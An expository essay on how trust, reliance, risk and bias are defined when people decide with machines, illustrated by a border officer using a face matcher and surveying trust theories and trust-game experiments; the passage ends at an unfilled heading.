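# Trust as Risk-Taking Under Uncertainty and Its Effect on Bias in Human-Machine Decisions

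## What do trust, risk, reliance and bias mean when a person decides with a machine?

Trust in automation is a field of research on how far people depend on machines whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Psychologists and engineers have worked on it since the 1980s, at first mostly in aviation, the military, banking and manufacturing. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces the field from those early studies to present-day AI. Many theories in the field tie trust to risk. *Assessing Risks of Biases in Cognitive Decision Support Systems* (Lai, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) characterises trust by the "risks taken by a trustor in the presence of uncertainty", and adds that declining trust can increase bias. Researchers use nearly every word in those two claims in more than one sense, and the second claim is true, false or untested depending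 on which sense is meant.

### The officer and the face matcher

At an airport border check, a camera takes a traveller's picture and software compares it with the photograph on file. The screen shows "match". The border officer can accept the result and let the traveller through. She can check it by comparing the face with the passport herself, asking questions or taking fingerprints. Or she can reject it and treat the traveller as an impostor, a person using someone else's document.

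Real borders now work much like this. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors, became fully operational in April 2026. It had recorded more than 45 million crossings by the end of March, according to *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (Wahl, 2026). In the United States, a rule published in the Federal Register (2025) allows officers to photograph all non-citizens on entry and departure. According to Biometric Update's *New CBP rule paves the way for nationwide biometric exit system*, a successful match sends a "clear" to the officer or airline, while a failed match leads to a manual inspection of the traveller's documents. The procedure itself therefore favours accepting a match and checking a failed one.

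In the vocabulary of the field the officer is the trustor, the one who trusts, and the face matcher is the trustee. The matcher can err in two ways. If the officer's job is to catch impostors, then "no match" is the alarm. A false alarm occurs when the screen shows "no match" for a genuine traveller, and a miss occurs when it shows "match" for an impostor. (Engineers call the false alarm a false non-match and the miss a false match, which is confusing at first, since the miss is the one with "match" in its name.)

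Reliability means how often the machine is right. The American rule cites government tests in which the technology matched travellers at a rate above 98 percent. Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025) gives the border agency's own minimum accuracy for its algorithm as 97 percent. The officer needs to know the chance that the "match" now on her screen is correct, which neither figure gives. That chance also depends on how many of the travellers are impostors. An invented airport, for example, might have 100,000 travellers, of whom 100 are impostors, and a matcher that recognises 98 percent of genuine travellers and wrongly matches 1 percent of impostors.

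| | Screen shows "match" | Screen shows "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| 99,900 genuine travellers | 97,902 | 1,998 (false alarms) |
| 100 impostors | 1 (miss) | 99 |

The machine is right about 98 percent of all travellers. But only 1 of its 97,903 "match" answers is wrong, while less than 5 percent of its "no match" answers (99 of 2,097) are right. An officer who trusted both answers equally would be badly mistaken about at least one of them.

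### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

A trust attitude is what a person believes or feels about how far a machine will serve her goals. Researchers usually measure it with ratings. Theories disagree on whether trust is the belief, the willingness to depend or the act itself, but most work on machines starts from the attitude. In *Risk, Trust, and Bias*, a companion paper, Lai, Oliveira and colleagues (2020) define trust more narrowly as the subjective probability that the trustee will do what the trustor's goal depends on, and trustworthiness as the objective probability of the same thing. Calibration is how closely the two probabilities agree. If the officer thinks a "match" is right nine times in ten, and it is almost always right, her trust is too low.

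Reliance is acting on the machine's output, whether or not the person trusts it. One officer may think little of the face-matching software but rely on it anyway, accepting every "match" because two hundred people are waiting and her supervisor is watching the queue. Another may think highly of the software but hardly rely on it, because her instructions require her to compare every face by eye. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating trust as a perception and reliance as observable behaviour. When the first officer accepts a "match" without checking, she also takes what theorists call a trusting action, since she is exposed to loss if the software is wrong.

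Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish between the judgement that a system is trustworthy, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour. They point out that questionnaires often mix the first two by asking people, in the same scale, whether they trust a system and whether it is reliable. A high trust score may therefore reflect little more than an opinion about the system's accuracy.

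Reliance has a measurement problem of its own. Suppose the officer looked at the traveller, thought "same person", and then saw "match". She lets him through, but nobody can tell from this whether the machine had any influence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that counting agreement with an AI lumps such cases together with real reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, get around it by looking only at disagreements. Their reliance level is

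γ = Pr(final decision = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ person's own answer),

in words, how often the person goes with the machine when the two differ. This is clean, but it has a cost. The formula presupposes that the person formed a view of her own, and Guo and colleagues say openly that they find reliance hard to conceive of otherwise. An officer who has stopped looking at faces altogether has no such view. By any ordinary standard she relies on the matcher more than anyone, and the formula cannot register her. Laboratory studies mostly avoid the difficulty by design: in 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first decided alone and saw the advice afterwards. Border officers often get the two together.

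### Risk, stakes and not knowing the odds

Risk is the probability of a bad outcome combined with its severity. Lai and colleagues write it as a function, Risk = F(Impact, Probability), and for a security checkpoint they turn the function into a weighted sum:

Risk = (cost of a false match × false-match rate) + (cost of a false non-match × false-non-match rate).

A false match grants access to the wrong person, while a false non-match inconveniences a traveller, so they set the costs at 10 to 1. These costs are the stakes: what someone stands to lose if the decision is wrong. For travellers born in the 1930s, their face matcher had a false-match rate of 0.0012 and a false-non-match rate of 0.0208, which gives 10 × 0.0012 + 1 × 0.0208 = 0.0328. (The paper prints 0.2092, because its worked example multiplies the wrong rate by ten.)

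The sum leaves out how rare impostors are, which matters a lot at a border. In the invented airport above, there is one miss against 1,998 false alarms. If a miss is weighted 10 to 1 against a false alarm, the false alarms still account for almost the whole risk. A missed impostor would have to be about two thousand times as harmful as a delayed traveller for the two risks to be equal. Whether it is that harmful is a judgement about security and fairness, which error rates cannot settle. The officer is the trustor, but much of the risk she takes falls on other people. A genuine traveller stopped by a false alarm misses a flight, the public bears the harm from a missed impostor, and the officer suffers from either error only to the extent that someone holds her responsible.

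An error rate that a single officer might reasonably ignore can produce many errors across a whole border system. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in its 2025 guidance for managers of the Entry/Exit System, cites an estimate of roughly 300 million crossings a year and warns that the rate of false results "will never be zero". An error in one crossing per thousand would affect 300,000 crossings a year.

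All of this assumes that the error rates are known. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is different from risk. If careful tests put the false-match rate at 1 percent, the officer faces a risk she can weigh. But if the cameras are new, the light is poor and nobody has tested the system on children, the rate might be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Her best guess could still be 1 percent, but a level of trust that suits the low figure is reckless at the high one, and more testing could change what she ought to do. Her decision is harder with some travellers, because overall accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable the system is for a particular person. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in its companion guidance for border guards, lists children, people with darker skin tones and people with facial injuries among those whose biometric data may be less reliable.

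In definitions of trust, "uncertainty" tends to cover both not knowing whether a particular match is right and not knowing how often matches are right. Formal models usually deal only with the first. Lai and colleagues note that one could replace single probabilities with intervals (between 0.1 and 10 percent, for example), but they use single values in their own calculations.

### Three things called bias

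In statistics, bias is a systematic over- or underestimate of some quantity. For example, an agency that tests its matcher only on sharp, well-lit photographs will consistently overestimate the matcher's accuracy, even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

People who call an algorithm biased usually mean that its error rates differ across groups. The matcher that Lai and colleagues ran on FERET, a face database from the 1990s, failed to recognise women in 12.3 percent of cases and men in 7.5 percent. Whether systems in use today have such gaps is disputed. Nextgov reports that the American border agency finds no demographic differences in its operational data. The European agency, however, tells guards to be vigilant with the groups named above.

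Decision bias here means a person's systematic tendency to side with the machine's output, or to go against it, more than its reliability and the stakes justify. An officer who accepts every "match" at the invented airport is wrong once in nearly 98,000 times, so she would count as biased only if that one error were extremely serious. Own-race bias, the well-known tendency to recognise faces from one's own racial group better than others, does not by itself count as decision bias, because it is a weakness in how the officer sees faces and need not involve any attitude to the software.

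Whether declining trust increases bias depends on which of these senses of "bias" is meant. For bias in the algorithm, the claim is mostly false, because the matcher's error rates for women and men stay the same when an officer loses faith in it, unless she responds by changing its settings. In another sense, the claim is true by definition. The companion paper by Lai and colleagues defines the "bias of trust" as baseline trust minus trust after the person has learned something about the system, so any fall in trust counts as a positive bias. Only when bias means an officer's leaning could the claim turn out to be either true or false. Lai and colleagues did not test that version. Their model includes the operator's bias, but they did not measure it and calculated only the risk from the matcher's errors.

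### Four outcomes of advice

Advice is right or wrong, and the person in the end follows or rejects it. The table below lists the four combinations for an officer whose screen shows "match", using the names from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence: a genuine traveller passes | Detrimental override: a genuine traveller faces detention or delay (aversion) |
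| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence: an impostor passes (over-reliance) | Corrective override: the officer stops an impostor |

Over-reliance is the lower left cell and aversion the upper right. Li and colleagues use the older terms misuse, which includes automation bias, and disuse, which includes algorithm aversion. Checking takes time but has no cell of its own, because an officer who checks still ends up following or rejecting the machine's advice.

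Over-reliance on the machine is different from leniency, which is a tendency to let people in. An officer who wrongly follows a "no match" result over-relies on the machine by stopping an innocent person. The two tendencies coincide whenever the machine's answer is "match".

Studies also differ on what they count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis add the person's own first decision, which turns four combinations into eight. Suppose the officer first takes an impostor for the genuine passport holder, then sees a wrong "match", and lets him through. On what they call the traditional view, this is over-reliance. On a newer view, which ten of their 22 studies adopt, it is not, because the advice did not change the officer's decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the newer view and counts over-reliance only when people drop a correct decision in favour of wrong advice. Two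 experiments can therefore report different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

A deeper problem with the table is that it grades a decision by its outcome, which the officer does not know when she decides. Fok and Weld (2023) illustrate this in *In Search of Verifiability* with two loan applications that have identical details and identical AI advice, where one borrower later repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nothing could have told the cases apart in advance. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the machine is expected to do better than the person. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time, advised by a system that is right 99.999 percent of the time, should follow it when unsure, and a rare error would not make that reliance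 inappropriate.

This seems the better standard, and it explains why over-reliance has to include checking less than the stakes justify as well as following advice that proves wrong. How much checking is justified depends on how the burden of a check compares with the harm of wrongly accepting the advice. But this standard still has the problem of unknown odds. Fok and Weld ask whether the expectation should rest on the machine's general record, the features of the case at hand, or the machine's tendency to err in one direction. For a child at an untested camera, these could lead to different expectations.

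Guo and colleagues formalize the same idea by comparing a person's reliance level with that of an ideal decision-maker who reads all the available evidence correctly. Reliance above the ideal level is over-reliance, and reliance below it is under-reliance. They separate out errors that come from following the machine in the wrong cases, which can happen at any reliance level, and call these discrimination loss.

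An invented case shows that an officer who over-relies on a matcher by the formal test can make fewer errors than one who does not. Suppose an officer and the matcher disagree about 100 travellers, the matcher is right about 70 of them, and a perfect reader of the evidence could tell which 70. The first officer follows the matcher 70 times but chooses when to do so no better than chance. On average she follows wrong advice 21 times and rejects right advice 21 times, which makes 42 errors with no leaning toward or away from the matcher. A second officer, no better at telling the cases apart, follows the matcher 90 times. On average she follows wrong advice 27 times and rejects right advice 7 times, which makes 34 errors. Of these, 20 come from her excessive level of reliance, because even a perfect reader who had to side with the matcher 90 times would be wrong in 20 of them. The other 14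 are discrimination loss. For someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, leaning toward a machine that is usually right may be sensible.

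## Why define trust by the risk a person accepts?

An officer who could tell for certain whether two photographs showed the same person would not need to trust a face matcher. She needs trust because the matcher can be wrong, a wrong answer does harm, and she cannot check everything. Nearly all theorists of trust accept this, but they disagree about whether trust is her estimate of how likely the matcher is to be right, her willingness to go ahead, or her act of letting the traveller through. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed work from several disciplines and criticised it for leaving unclear whether risk comes before trust, is the same thing as trust, or results from it. The definition determines what an experimenter must measure before claiming that trust rose or fell.

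### Trust as a choice, trust as a probability

*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) reproduces an early definition of trust, proposed by the psychologist Morton Deutsch in 1958. A person trusts that something will happen if he expects it, acts on the expectation, and sees that he will lose more if wrong than he will gain if right. An officer who accepts a "match" without checking it fits this definition well. She saves half a minute if the match is correct, but lets in an impostor if it is wrong.

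In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) kept Deutsch's condition that the possible loss outweighs the possible gain, but emphasized choice. People who leave the house each morning without a weapon do not usually consider carrying one, and Luhmann calls their state confidence. People who hire a babysitter and go out for the evening could have stayed at home, and Luhmann calls what they do trust. When things go wrong, someone who was confident blames the world, while someone who trusted may regret her own decision. For the same reason, Luhmann separates danger, which exists whatever a person does, from risk, which she takes on by deciding. The sociologist James Coleman also treated trust as a choice, describing it as a bet that a person takes when the odds are good enough for what she could win or lose.

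Castelfranchi and Falcone see no good reason to require that the possible loss exceed the possible gain. People trust each other in small matters too, and relying on a colleague's promise to post a letter takes a little trust even if not much depends on the letter. They also point out that the requirement depends on what counts as loss. When a plan fails, the trustor loses the hoped-for benefit as well as the time and effort already spent. If all of that counts, the possible loss is always greater than the possible gain, and the requirement rules out nothing. If only additional damage counts, it rules out many ordinary cases. They hold that trust comes in degrees and that a greater perceived risk calls for more of it, with no cut-off. Only the decision to act is yes or no. This view seems right, and it keeps Deutsch's useful point that the trustor knows she could get hurt.

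Diego Gambetta, a sociologist who edited the volume containing Luhmann's essay, defined trust as an estimate of probability. In his definition, which Mayer and colleagues quote, trusting someone means thinking that person is likely enough to do something beneficial, or at least harmless, that one would consider cooperating with them. Lai and colleagues similarly define trust as a subjective probability.

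The economist Oliver Williamson concluded from definitions of this kind that "reference to trust adds nothing" to an account of someone accepting a risk. If trust is only a probability, economists already have a word for it. He would have kept the word "trust" for family, friends and lovers. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply with the example of a father who worries about a young man accompanying his daughter. The father asks his son, who goes to the young man's school, about the young man's upbringing, character and morals. He has no interest in the young man's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A probability alone cannot explain why some facts matter to the father and others do not. Explaining this requires an account of the beliefs that the probability comes from.

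The same holds for machines. Suppose two officers both think a "match" is 95 percent likely to be right. One has doubts because the light in the hall is poor, and a better lamp would satisfy her. The other suspects that the supplier tested the software only on easy photographs, and she wants an independent test. Williamson has a point about a decision on a single traveller, since both officers face the same odds and should do the same thing. But they want different precautions, and the same news would change their estimates differently. A theory that included only the probability could not predict either of these differences.

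### The model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman

Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations, but researchers who study machines have borrowed from them more than from almost anyone else. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, based on the expectation that this person will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them.

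Mayer and colleagues' model of trust starts with the trustor's propensity to trust, a stable trait that matters most while she knows nothing about the particular trustee. As she learns more, she judges his ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is his competence in the area in question, so a good analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much he wants to do her good, apart from any profit to himself. Integrity is how far he keeps to principles that she finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues illustrate the three with an employee choosing a mentor. A manager may know the company thoroughly and be known for his honesty. But if he has no particular attachment to the employee, she would be unwise to confide in him, because he might use her admission of a mistake in whatever way helps the company most.

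The three judgements and the propensity together produce trust, the willingness to be vulnerable. The trustor compares this willingness with the risk she perceives in the situation. If her trust exceeds the perceived risk, she acts, and Mayer and colleagues call the act "risk taking in relationship". For instance, a supervisor gives an important account to a subordinate instead of handling it herself. The outcome changes her opinion of the subordinate's ability, benevolence or integrity, and the new opinion influences her next decision.

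Perceived risk here means the likely gains and losses judged from factors such as the size of the account or the temper of the client, leaving out anything the supervisor believes about this subordinate. If those beliefs were included, her doubts about the subordinate would count twice, once as low trust and once as high risk.

The most important claim in Mayer and colleagues' model is that "one does not need to risk anything in order to trust", whereas anyone who performs a trusting action must risk something. A supervisor who is willing to hand an account to a subordinate trusts that person, but if no account comes up that year, she is never exposed to loss. Trust and the trusting action therefore need separate measures. Mayer and colleagues recommend measuring trust with a questionnaire about willingness and the trusting action by observing behaviour. They count monitoring as evidence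 that a person is not taking the risk. By that standard, the officer who compares every face by eye takes little risk on the matcher, whatever she thinks of it.

The separation also lets Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from things that look like it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any foul play, which leaves the employee with little vulnerability. Thomas Hobbes used the word "trust" in nearly the opposite way. According to *Risk and Trust*, a handbook chapter, he reserved it for rational confidence that other people will cooperate under a powerful authority that enforces promises. For Mayer and colleagues, such an authority makes trust less necessary. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, employees can predict his reaction but would not trust him with such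 news.

In the model, the trustor compares her level of trust with her level of perceived risk, but the two have no common unit. If an officer's trust is 4 on a five-point scale, the model gives no way to tell whether that exceeds the risk she perceives in accepting a "match". The model predicts that more trust should lead to more risk-taking and more perceived risk to less, but it does not predict the point at which a particular person will act.

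### Attitude, intention and what lies between them

Most studies of automation use the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 paper, *Trust in automation*. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Lee and See place this attitude in a chain that the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein had proposed for behaviour in general. Beliefs about the machine lead to an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

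Lee and See define trust as an attitude rather than an intention or an act. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, and a definition that included behaviour would mix their effects with the effect of trust. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. If researchers defined trust as the intention or the act, they would attribute her failure to use the controller to distrust. Lee and See also adapt the three judgements about a trustee to machines, replacing ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

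Lee and See thus use "trust" for the attitude, while Mayer and colleagues use it for the intention, the next link in the chain. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) combines the two in one model. A person weighs the attitude, which the paper calls perceived trustworthiness, against perceived risk. The result is trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, a yes-or-no willingness to depend on the machine. For example, people who say that they trust their car to cross the country may still rent another for the journey. They express the attitude, but by renting they show that they lack the intention.

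Wisniewski and colleagues express both perceived trustworthiness and perceived risk as ranges of outcomes with probabilities. Perceived trustworthiness is what the driver expects to happen if she follows her navigation system, and perceived risk is what she expects if she stays on her usual route. Both are now measured in minutes early or late for work, so she can weigh one against the other, a step the older model left unclear.

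But the repair reverses the role of risk. In Mayer and colleagues' model, greater perceived risk makes a trusting action less likely, because the risk lies in depending on the other party. In Wisniewski and colleagues' model, the risk lies in doing without the machine. If the driver believes that an accident has blocked her usual road, going her own way looks worse, so she is more inclined to follow the navigation system. An officer might plausibly check more matches because missing an impostor would be terrible, or fewer because she has come to think that her own eye is worse than the software. Researchers who ask participants how risky a situation feels, without asking which course of action they have in mind, could therefore find either a positive or a negative relationship with trust.

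The joint model also changes what counts as a mistake. By the usual standard, a person's trust is appropriate if it matches what the machine can do. Wisniewski and colleagues describe a driver who judges her outdated navigation system quite accurately but underrates her own knowledge of the roads, so she follows the system when she should not. Correcting her beliefs about the machine would not help, because her mistake is about her own knowledge.

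Trust is also only one of the attitudes that lead to reliance. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presents a model in which trust and other attitudes come just before behaviour, and personality and general beliefs about machines can influence people at every stage. Because so many other factors affect reliance, a weak correlation between trust and reliance would not by itself refute any of these theories.

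### Trust in an AI as trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) return to vulnerability in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* and make it a strict requirement for trust. In their account, a person trusts an AI model if she perceives it as able to keep to some contract, meaning any behaviour she counts on, and accepts vulnerability to what it does. She must also perceive a risk, which means believing that some outcome would be bad for her and that it could really happen. If either belief is missing, she does not trust the model, however highly she rates it.

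The contract matters because people usually trust a machine to do something specific, rather than trusting it in general. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is no more accurate than a coin flip. A user then learns that it is usually right about one group of cases and usually wrong about another. The model has not improved, but she can now sensibly trust it on the first group. At the invented airport, the contract "a match is correct" deserves far more trust than the contract "a non-match is correct". If an officer were asked on a questionnaire whether she trusts the matcher, her answer would combine her trust in both contracts.

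Jacovi and colleagues also define trust as warranted if changing the machine's actual ability to keep the contract would change the trust. Suppose an officer trusts the matcher because the screen looks modern and expensive. If an engineer secretly made the software worse, her trust would stay the same, so it is unwarranted even if the software is excellent. Her trust could equal the matcher's reliability exactly, but only by coincidence. To test this in experiments, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, altering how good the machine really is, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

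Much laboratory research does not meet their requirement of risk. They argue that asking participants whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because the participants lose nothing when the model errs. They sorted seven datasets from a benchmark for explainable language models by how long the texts take to read and by whether a mistake would hurt anyone. Only two or three were suitable for studying trust. The sorting was rough, since they used the number of words to estimate effort, but the complaint applies to any experiment in which participants lose nothing when the advice is wrong.

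Mayer and colleagues hold that a person who is willing to take a risk already trusts, even if she has not yet risked anything. Jacovi and colleagues write that the question of trust does not arise unless the user assumes a risk by trusting. The two views are closer if "risk" means a risk the user foresees rather than one she has already taken, and the formal definition by Jacovi and colleagues allows this reading because it refers to perceiving risk. An experimenter would still have to choose between the two meanings, because a participant who imagines trusting a machine with something valuable foresees a risk but has not taken one.

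### Officers who trust and officers who only seem to

Cases where risk and trust diverge show how much the definitions differ. The officer who doubted the matcher relied on it under pressure from the queue, and her instructions kept the officer who admired it from relying on it. A third officer has never considered that a "match" could be wrong.

| Whose definition | Doubts it, but accepts | Thinks well of it, but must check | Never considers error |
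|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | No trust: she lacks the expectation | No trust: she does not act on it | No trust: she sees no possible loss |
| Luhmann | Trust: she chose, and may regret it | No trust: she made no risky choice | Confidence |
| Gambetta | No trust | Trust | Trust |
| Mayer and colleagues | No trust | Trust, if she would be willing to skip the check | No trust: she recognises no risk |
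| Lee and See | No trust | Trust | Trust: the situation is uncertain even if she does not notice |
| Jacovi and colleagues | No trust | Doubtful: she accepts no vulnerability | No trust: she perceives no risk |

Some of these verdicts involve interpretation, since none of the theorists had border officers in mind. Most people would say that the officer in the last column, who never considers error, trusts the machine far too much, but on four of the six definitions she does not trust it at all. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship ran aground. If it never occurred to the crew that the system could fail, a theory that defines trust as accepting risk cannot attribute the accident to trust. On such a theory, the crew had no trust to reduce, and they would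 have had to become aware of the risk before they could trust the system. Counting this kind of complacency as "too much trust" requires the attitude definition.

Two further cases favour the definitions built on accepted risk. An officer who is about to leave the service, and who does not care whether impostors get in, accepts matches without checking them. She behaves like a colleague who has great faith in the software, but she has nothing at stake, so it would be strange to say she trusts it. Another officer works at a booth where the passport reader is broken, the queue has no second lane and her superiors forbid delays. She accepts the matcher's answer because she has no alternative. Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives as one reason people cooperate without trust, and in Luhmann's terms she had no choice to regret. Counting accepted matches would put all these officers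 in the same category.

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust applies only where the trustor perceives the trustee as acting with a will of its own. In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because the weather is not a party to whom he could make himself vulnerable. It is far from obvious that a face matcher has more of a will than the weather.

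### Trusting a person and taking a gamble

If trust amounts to accepting a risk, people should treat a stranger who repays their trust six times in ten like a lottery that pays out six times in ten. Economists have tested this with variants of the trust game. In the best-known version, a sender receives $10 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return. A sender who expected the stranger to return nothing would send nothing, but senders in many countries regularly send sizeable amounts.

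Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser simplified the game in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004) so that they could compare it with a gamble. A participant could take a sure payoff of 10, or take a chance that would leave her with either 15 or 8. In one condition a stranger decided which. He would get 15 himself if he was fair and 22 if he left her with 8. In another condition a chance device decided, with exactly the same payoffs for her and for the stranger. Each participant stated the lowest probability of the good outcome at which she would take the chance. Someone who cares only about her average winnings is indifferent when

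8 + 7p = 10,

which gives p = 2/7, or about 29 percent. It makes no difference to this sum whether a person or a device decides. But it made a difference to the participants. On average they asked for odds of roughly one in three from the device and better than one in two from the stranger. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the gap betrayal aversion: people dislike losing because somebody chose to exploit them, over and above the loss itself.

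The method may account for part of the gap. Participants do best by stating their true minimum, but someone who misunderstands the procedure may name a high figure as an opening bid. This mistake may be more likely with a person than with a device, because people are more used to bargaining with other people. Concern about the stranger's winnings cannot explain the gap, however, because the stranger's payoffs were the same in both conditions.

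Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson's *Is Trust a Risky Decision?* (2004) tested whether people who are cautious about risk also trust less, as they should if trusting is a gamble. Participants played a trust game. To measure their attitudes to risk, they also answered a questionnaire on thrill-seeking and chose between gambles for money. The choices between gambles did not predict who trusted. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because single measures of risk attitude are unreliable and because trust also depends on what people expect of strangers. Someone who likes risk but thinks badly of strangers may send as little money as a cautious person who thinks well of them. Taken with the result on betrayal, though, the finding counts against the idea that trusting another person is only a form of risk-taking.

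Betrayal aversion ought to be absent, or at least weaker, when the partner is a machine. In 2022, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues ran a trust game for real money, described in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, in which 44 people played with either a human or a small humanoid robot. Each participant started with $50 and in every round lent the partner between $1 and $13. The partner then ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes worth money, and paid something back. In the third and fourth of five rounds, the partner either ran badly and bumped into buildings, ran well but returned less than it had promised, or collected mainly red boxes, whose value it could keep for itself. The participant got the same amount back in each case, so only the apparent reason differed. Both the human and the robot partners were recordings.

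Lending fell from round to round with both partners, and the reason for the disappointment made no measurable difference to the amounts. After the violations, however, participants risked more money with the robot than with the human, although Alarcon and colleagues had predicted that poor performance and broken promises would reduce trust in the robot more. Integrity ratings may partly explain this result. When the partner broke its promise, participants rated the human's integrity lower than the robot's, and Alarcon and colleagues suggest that participants may not have seen the robot as capable of betrayal.

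This fits the findings of Bohnet and Zeckhauser, but the experiment is weak evidence. Its 44 participants were split across six combinations of partner and violation, with about seven in each, and Alarcon and colleagues describe the sample as underpowered. The difference in integrity ratings was not statistically significant. The robot also sat beside the participant, moving and talking, while the human partner went to another room. Participants may also have wondered why a robot would want money. In a better experiment, participants would state the minimum odds they would accept, as they did for Bohnet and Zeckhauser, from a person, a chance device and a machine with the same known record. If people treated the machine like the chance device, trust in machines would look like an ordinary bet.

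### Trust or mere reliance

Many philosophers would distinguish trust from reliance without needing that experiment. Annette Baier argued for the distinction in 1986. These philosophers use "reliance" for the attitude of counting on something, whereas researchers on automation use it for behaviour. Someone who relies on a stool to hold their weight may be hurt and annoyed if it breaks, but the stool has not betrayed them. People can also be relied on without being trusted. In Baier's example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been late, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Katherine Hawley later argued explicitly that to trust someone is to rely on them to meet a commitment.

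The argument against "trust in machines" is that we can trust only what can betray us, and only something that has commitments, or could have shown goodwill and did not, can betray us. A face matcher has neither commitments nor goodwill, so the officer relies on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on him, and "trust" is a figure of speech. Mayer and colleagues, whose definition engineers borrow, exclude the weather from the things we can trust on much the same ground. The argument is also stronger if people demand better odds from a partner who can betray them, because the distinction between trust and reliance then matches a difference in behaviour. In that case, findings about trust between people will not automatically hold for machines.

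Jacovi and colleagues reply that "reliance" is the wrong word for what users feel, because people treat AI models as if they had intentions. Users do treat them this way, but Jacovi and colleagues also accept that an AI has no real intent, so trust in it would rest on a mistake. They class the use of automation to which nobody attributes intent as reliance, so an officer who regarded the matcher as a tool would not trust it at all. On that view, two officers with the same beliefs about the error rates and the same habit of accepting matches unchecked could differ in whether they trust the matcher, just because one of them attributes intent to it.

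A better reply is to set aside whether this counts as trust and examine the decision. The officer has goals, the matcher may fail, and she gives up a check she could have made because of her beliefs about how good the matcher is, how it works and what it is for. If those beliefs are wrong, errors follow whether or not she would feel betrayed. Her decision differs from a bet on a lottery ticket because she has to judge the odds from an understanding of the machine that she builds and revises, while a ticket's odds are printed. It may otherwise be no more than a bet. What we call it makes little difference to a study of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice. Betrayal would matter mainly for how good the odds must be before people accept the risk, and perhaps for how they react after a failure.

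The officer could also reasonably feel betrayed by the supplier if it knew that the software failed on children and kept quiet. Jacovi and colleagues classify this as trust between people, with the machine as a go-between, and leave it out of their model. This keeps the model simple, but an officer who has never seen the test data or the inside of the software may have little to rely on except the word of the people who built it and the agency that bought it.

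## How much trust justifies accepting a machine's output unchecked?

Mayer and colleagues compare trust with perceived risk but give the two no common unit. If trust is a probability, we can compare them numerically. The trust needed to accept an output unchecked then depends on what the trustor can lose, what she can gain and how much time, effort or money it would take her to check.

### Coleman's bet

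In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from the early 1980s, Coleman retells a story about the London merchant bank Hambros. Late one Friday, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the manager of the bank's Norwegian department. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract, relying only on his belief that the shipowner was honest and could repay.

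Coleman thinks the manager faced the same question as someone deciding whether to place a bet. Let p be the probability that the trustee proves trustworthy, G what the trustor gains if he does, and L what she loses if he does not. On average, trusting him brings in pG and costs (1 − p)L, so she should trust him if

pG > (1 − p)L.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's rule:

p / (1 − p) > L / G.

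The left side is the odds that the trustee is trustworthy. If the shipowner's future business was worth £10,000 to Hambros, the manager stood to lose twenty times what he could gain, so he needed odds better than 20 to 1, or a probability just above 95 percent. The participants in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game had 2 to lose and 5 to gain, so they needed odds of only 2 to 5, which is the same probability of 2/7 as before.

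The rule assumes that the trustor neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. A small bank that £200,000 could ruin might sensibly require p to be higher than 95 percent. Coleman also points out that p is often the least well known of the three quantities, and that people seek information to move their estimate of it well away from the point of indifference. A manager who puts p at 95 percent has good reason to make another telephone call, but much less reason if he puts it at 99.9 percent.

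### When to skip the check

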